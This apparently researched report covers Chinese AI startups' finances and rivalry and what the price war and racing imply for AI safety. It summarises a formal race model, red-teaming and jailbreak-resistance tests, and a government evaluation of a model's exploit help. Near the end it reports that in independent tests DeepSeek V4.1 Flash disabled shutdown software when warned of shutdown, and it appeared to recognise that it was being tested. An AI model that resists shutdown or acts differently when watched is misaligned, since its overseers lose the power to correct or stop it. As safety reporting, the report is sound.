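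Those ratios are just below the lowest ratio that Lee thought would sink a startup. Investors did not seem to mind. By June MiniMax's shares had risen more than fourfold and the company was worth $33.6 billion. Asked when MiniMax would make a profit, Yan Junjie said the industry's priority was still to speed up development. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, was at times worth more than $127 billion, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of $106 million.

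A listing at such prices helps a company stay solvent by letting it sell new shares to cover years of losses, but it is much weaker evidence that the business is sound. Zhipu's shares lost 40% in two days in July, after a rival released a better model. Sales were catching up, however. Sacra's *MiniMax* estimates that the company's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, extended over a year) grew from $100 million at the end of 2025 to $800 million in August 2026. MiniMax itself had confirmed more than $150 million in February.

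### Kimi K3 and the frontier

The rival model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that Moonshot placed K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. One independent ranking, by Arena, put it first. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so K3 was not winning customers by being the cheapest Chinese model.

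Lee thought a startup burning $500 million a year would face scrutiny even if it raised more than a billion. Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025, and Yang wrote to staff that the money would go toward adding chips "more aggressively" and speeding up K3. The company raised more than $700 million in February and about $2 billion in May, according to Li Yutong 李宇彤's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported that investors added $3.5 billion in July, far more than the $1–2 billion Moonshot first sought. These rounds total about $6.7 billion in seven months, close to ByteDance's reported budget for all of 2025.

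Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of December to $35 billion in July and about $50 billion by October. Its annual recurring revenue tripled between early March and June, but only to $300 million.

As of mid-2026, Lee had been wrong that only large companies could build the largest models and that investors would no longer fund such models. His forecast of three survivors had no date and may yet come true, but the number of competitors was growing. Meituan, a food-delivery company that had invested in Moonshot, had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and said it had used only Chinese chips. In mid-July, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, of which only DeepSeek was on Lee's list. But OpenRouter's ranking mostly reflects developers' choices and leaves out the heavy use of Doubao inside ByteDance's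 own apps.

### What independence was left

Yang had written in December that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public, because it could raise more from private investors than most companies raised in a listing. But in September 2026 it filed confidentially in Hong Kong, a story that LatePost broke, according to Osawa in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The company hoped to raise $3 billion, and Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gave early 2027 as the likely listing date. To satisfy regulators, Moonshot first had to replace its overseas holding company with a mainland Chinese one, so regulators, like Alibaba, had a say in how it organised itself.

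Moonshot also lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that it was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would run the model on their own clouds. Such deals would reduce Moonshot's reliance on Alibaba's servers but give three more tech giants a share of the income.

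Alibaba was already profiting from the startups. Its net income from interest and investments rose 322% to 87.5 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2026. KrASIA's *Has Alibaba’s AI bets started to meet the revenue test?* names MiniMax and Zhipu among the causes but doesn't give their share. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot could be worth even more. Later rounds will have diluted the original 36%, but even half of that would be worth $9 billion at a $50 billion valuation, about eleven times what Alibaba paid. These figures suggest that a startup's success could also enrich a giant that invested in it, although Cheng framed the question as startups against giants.

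Alibaba continued to compete with Moonshot while investing in it. It put more money into Moonshot in December and again in February. In early August, a week after Moonshot published K3's weights, Alibaba released its own new model, Qwen3.8-Max. DW's *中國AI競賽再升級 阿里巴巴推出最新模型* (2026) presented the release as another escalation of China's AI race.

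## What the competition implies for racing and safety

When Cheng interviewed Kai-Fu Lee in January 2025, she did not ask about AI safety or regulation. In Wallstreetcn's translation, her questions are about money, staff, the arrangement with Alibaba and whether startups could survive. She turns to AI's wider effects only near the end, recalling Lee's remark that work is a curse left over from the Industrial Revolution and his hope that a "Super Agent" might free people from tedious labour. She asks how he would spend the time, and he answers that he would keep working, as long as AI had not taken over his job.

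The interview came a day after the news of 01.AI's retreat, so Cheng's choice of questions isn't surprising, and one conversation is poor evidence of what she asks elsewhere. But she describes a crowded market in which startups face much richer rivals and impatient investors, and researchers who study AI races worry about similar conditions. The link to safety is an inference from her account, and she did not draw it in the interview.

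### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winning team's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

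A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. It doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε whenever that team wins, or by ε/n on average. Teams stop lowering safety when the two effects balance, at s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because capability then decides the race and lowering safety gains little.

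Knowing more about capabilities usually makes things worse. If every team can see every other, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
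|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. A later model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies the result about information. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn that they are close.

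### How well the price war fits

In the race model, a team gives up safety to finish sooner, and only one team can win. In a price war, a seller gains customers by making each token cheaper to produce. DeepSeek did this in 2024 by redesigning its model, and a more compact attention mechanism doesn't require skipping safety tests. Customers can also change suppliers every month, so a company that loses them may recover within months. In the later model, under most assumptions, races are at least as dangerous, and often more dangerous, when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. A contest that sellers can keep re-entering should therefore be less dangerous than one with a single finish.

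But the companies that cut prices were often also trying to build the best model, as ByteDance's reported 2025 budget suggests, and the race model fits that competition better. Low prices may even have slowed this race a little by making it harder for startups to fund larger models from sales.

01.AI's arrangement with Alibaba took one developer out of the race for the largest models. This resembles a merger, and Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging mergers is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, with e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, going from six teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 60%. The benefit in China was probably smaller, because other companies entered and 01.AI had given up its larger model months earlier.

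Enmity is harder to judge. Alibaba had a reason to welcome Moonshot's success because it owned a stake in the company, but Moonshot had no such reason to welcome Alibaba's. Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights, which lets competitors learn from them. AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* treats this as a form of shared research. This sharing might lower enmity, but it also lets everyone see how close the competitors are, and that knowledge is often dangerous in the race model.

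An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it built up a risk to the participant that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to appetite for risk alone. Baichuan's founder said in 2024 that some Chinese companies had trained models out of fear of falling behind. However, the participants were playing for their own rewards, whereas a developer's mistakes can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

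### Thin margins and cheap access

The simplest argument that low prices harm safety is that safety measures cost money. Testing a model before release takes staff and time, and a filter that checks each request uses computing power. Suppose a filter adds 5% to the cost of running a model that sells for 1 yuan per million tokens. If the model costs 0.95 yuan to run, the filter uses up nearly the whole margin. If it costs 0.30 yuan, the margin falls only from 70% to 68.5%. The pressure to cut safety measures is therefore greatest on companies that sell near or below cost, such as those giving a model away.

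Business customers will pay for some kinds of safety, though. A company that lets an AI agent read its email doesn't want a stranger to take control of the agent by sending a message. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help someone else write malicious software.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, one of Zhipu's models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, and that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. One would expect these results if Zhipu spent mainly on the safety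 its customers wanted, although CAISI did not investigate Zhipu's reasons.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its tendency to refuse, and even a perfect filter on Zhipu's own service wouldn't prevent that.

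Cheap inference makes the problem larger, because more people can run a model that needs fewer chips. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says China's open-weight developers favour efficient models that users can adapt to many purposes, and predicts that wide adoption of these models will affect AI governance and safety. The most capable models are spreading too. Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. In Moonshot's own tests, that model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

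The race model leaves this danger out because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. An open-weight model that finishes tenth can still help a criminal. But open weights also have a safety benefit. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and examine it on its own servers without asking Zhipu, and researchers elsewhere can do the same.

### Chinese release rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, nine months before the price war. They require any company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, in practice before launch. A free chatbot has to meet the same minimum requirements as an expensive one, so a seller can't save money by skipping them.

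The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They also focus heavily on the content a model may generate, forbidding, for example, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and false information. A model could meet those standards and still do what GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's exploit tests.

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, had already been testing models for some time. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it found serious risks in Chinese models but withheld the names in most of its results.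 That may make companies more willing to take part, but buyers can't use those results to choose a safer model.

### What developers promised and what testers found

On 21 May 2024, the day Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's price, governments at a summit in Seoul announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework stating at what point they would consider severe risks intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

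Two years later Zhipu had published no such framework, and neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek an F. All three got Fs both for assessing risks and for their plans to deal with threats to humanity's survival. The Index attributes much of the credit they received to Chinese regulation. It also found Zhipu more open than the other two.

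Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

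None of these findings shows that a price cut led to weaker safety work. SemiAnalysis's total includes more than three years before the price war, so it can't show whether disclosure fell afterwards. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F in the half-year when it made its 75% discount permanent, but Elon Musk's xAI also fell from D to F over the same period, and the French company Mistral scored lower than both. Low grades are common among developers that trail the leaders, in China and elsewhere.

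Chinese companies selling into the same market also produce models that differ widely in safety. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, tried to trick several models into giving harmful answers. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude resisted every attempt, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. Two of Alibaba's models resisted 84% and 32%. Such a large gap between models from one company suggests that price pressure does not determine how safe a model is.

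Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including some involving blackmail, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). However, after a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun said that developers sent the model about 33.6 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the week after its release, more than they sent to any other model there.

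A convincing case against the price war would need figures that these companies do not publish, such as spending on safety staff and the length of testing before and after May 2024. The evidence that the race to build the strongest model weakens safety commitments is better, and it concerns American companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.
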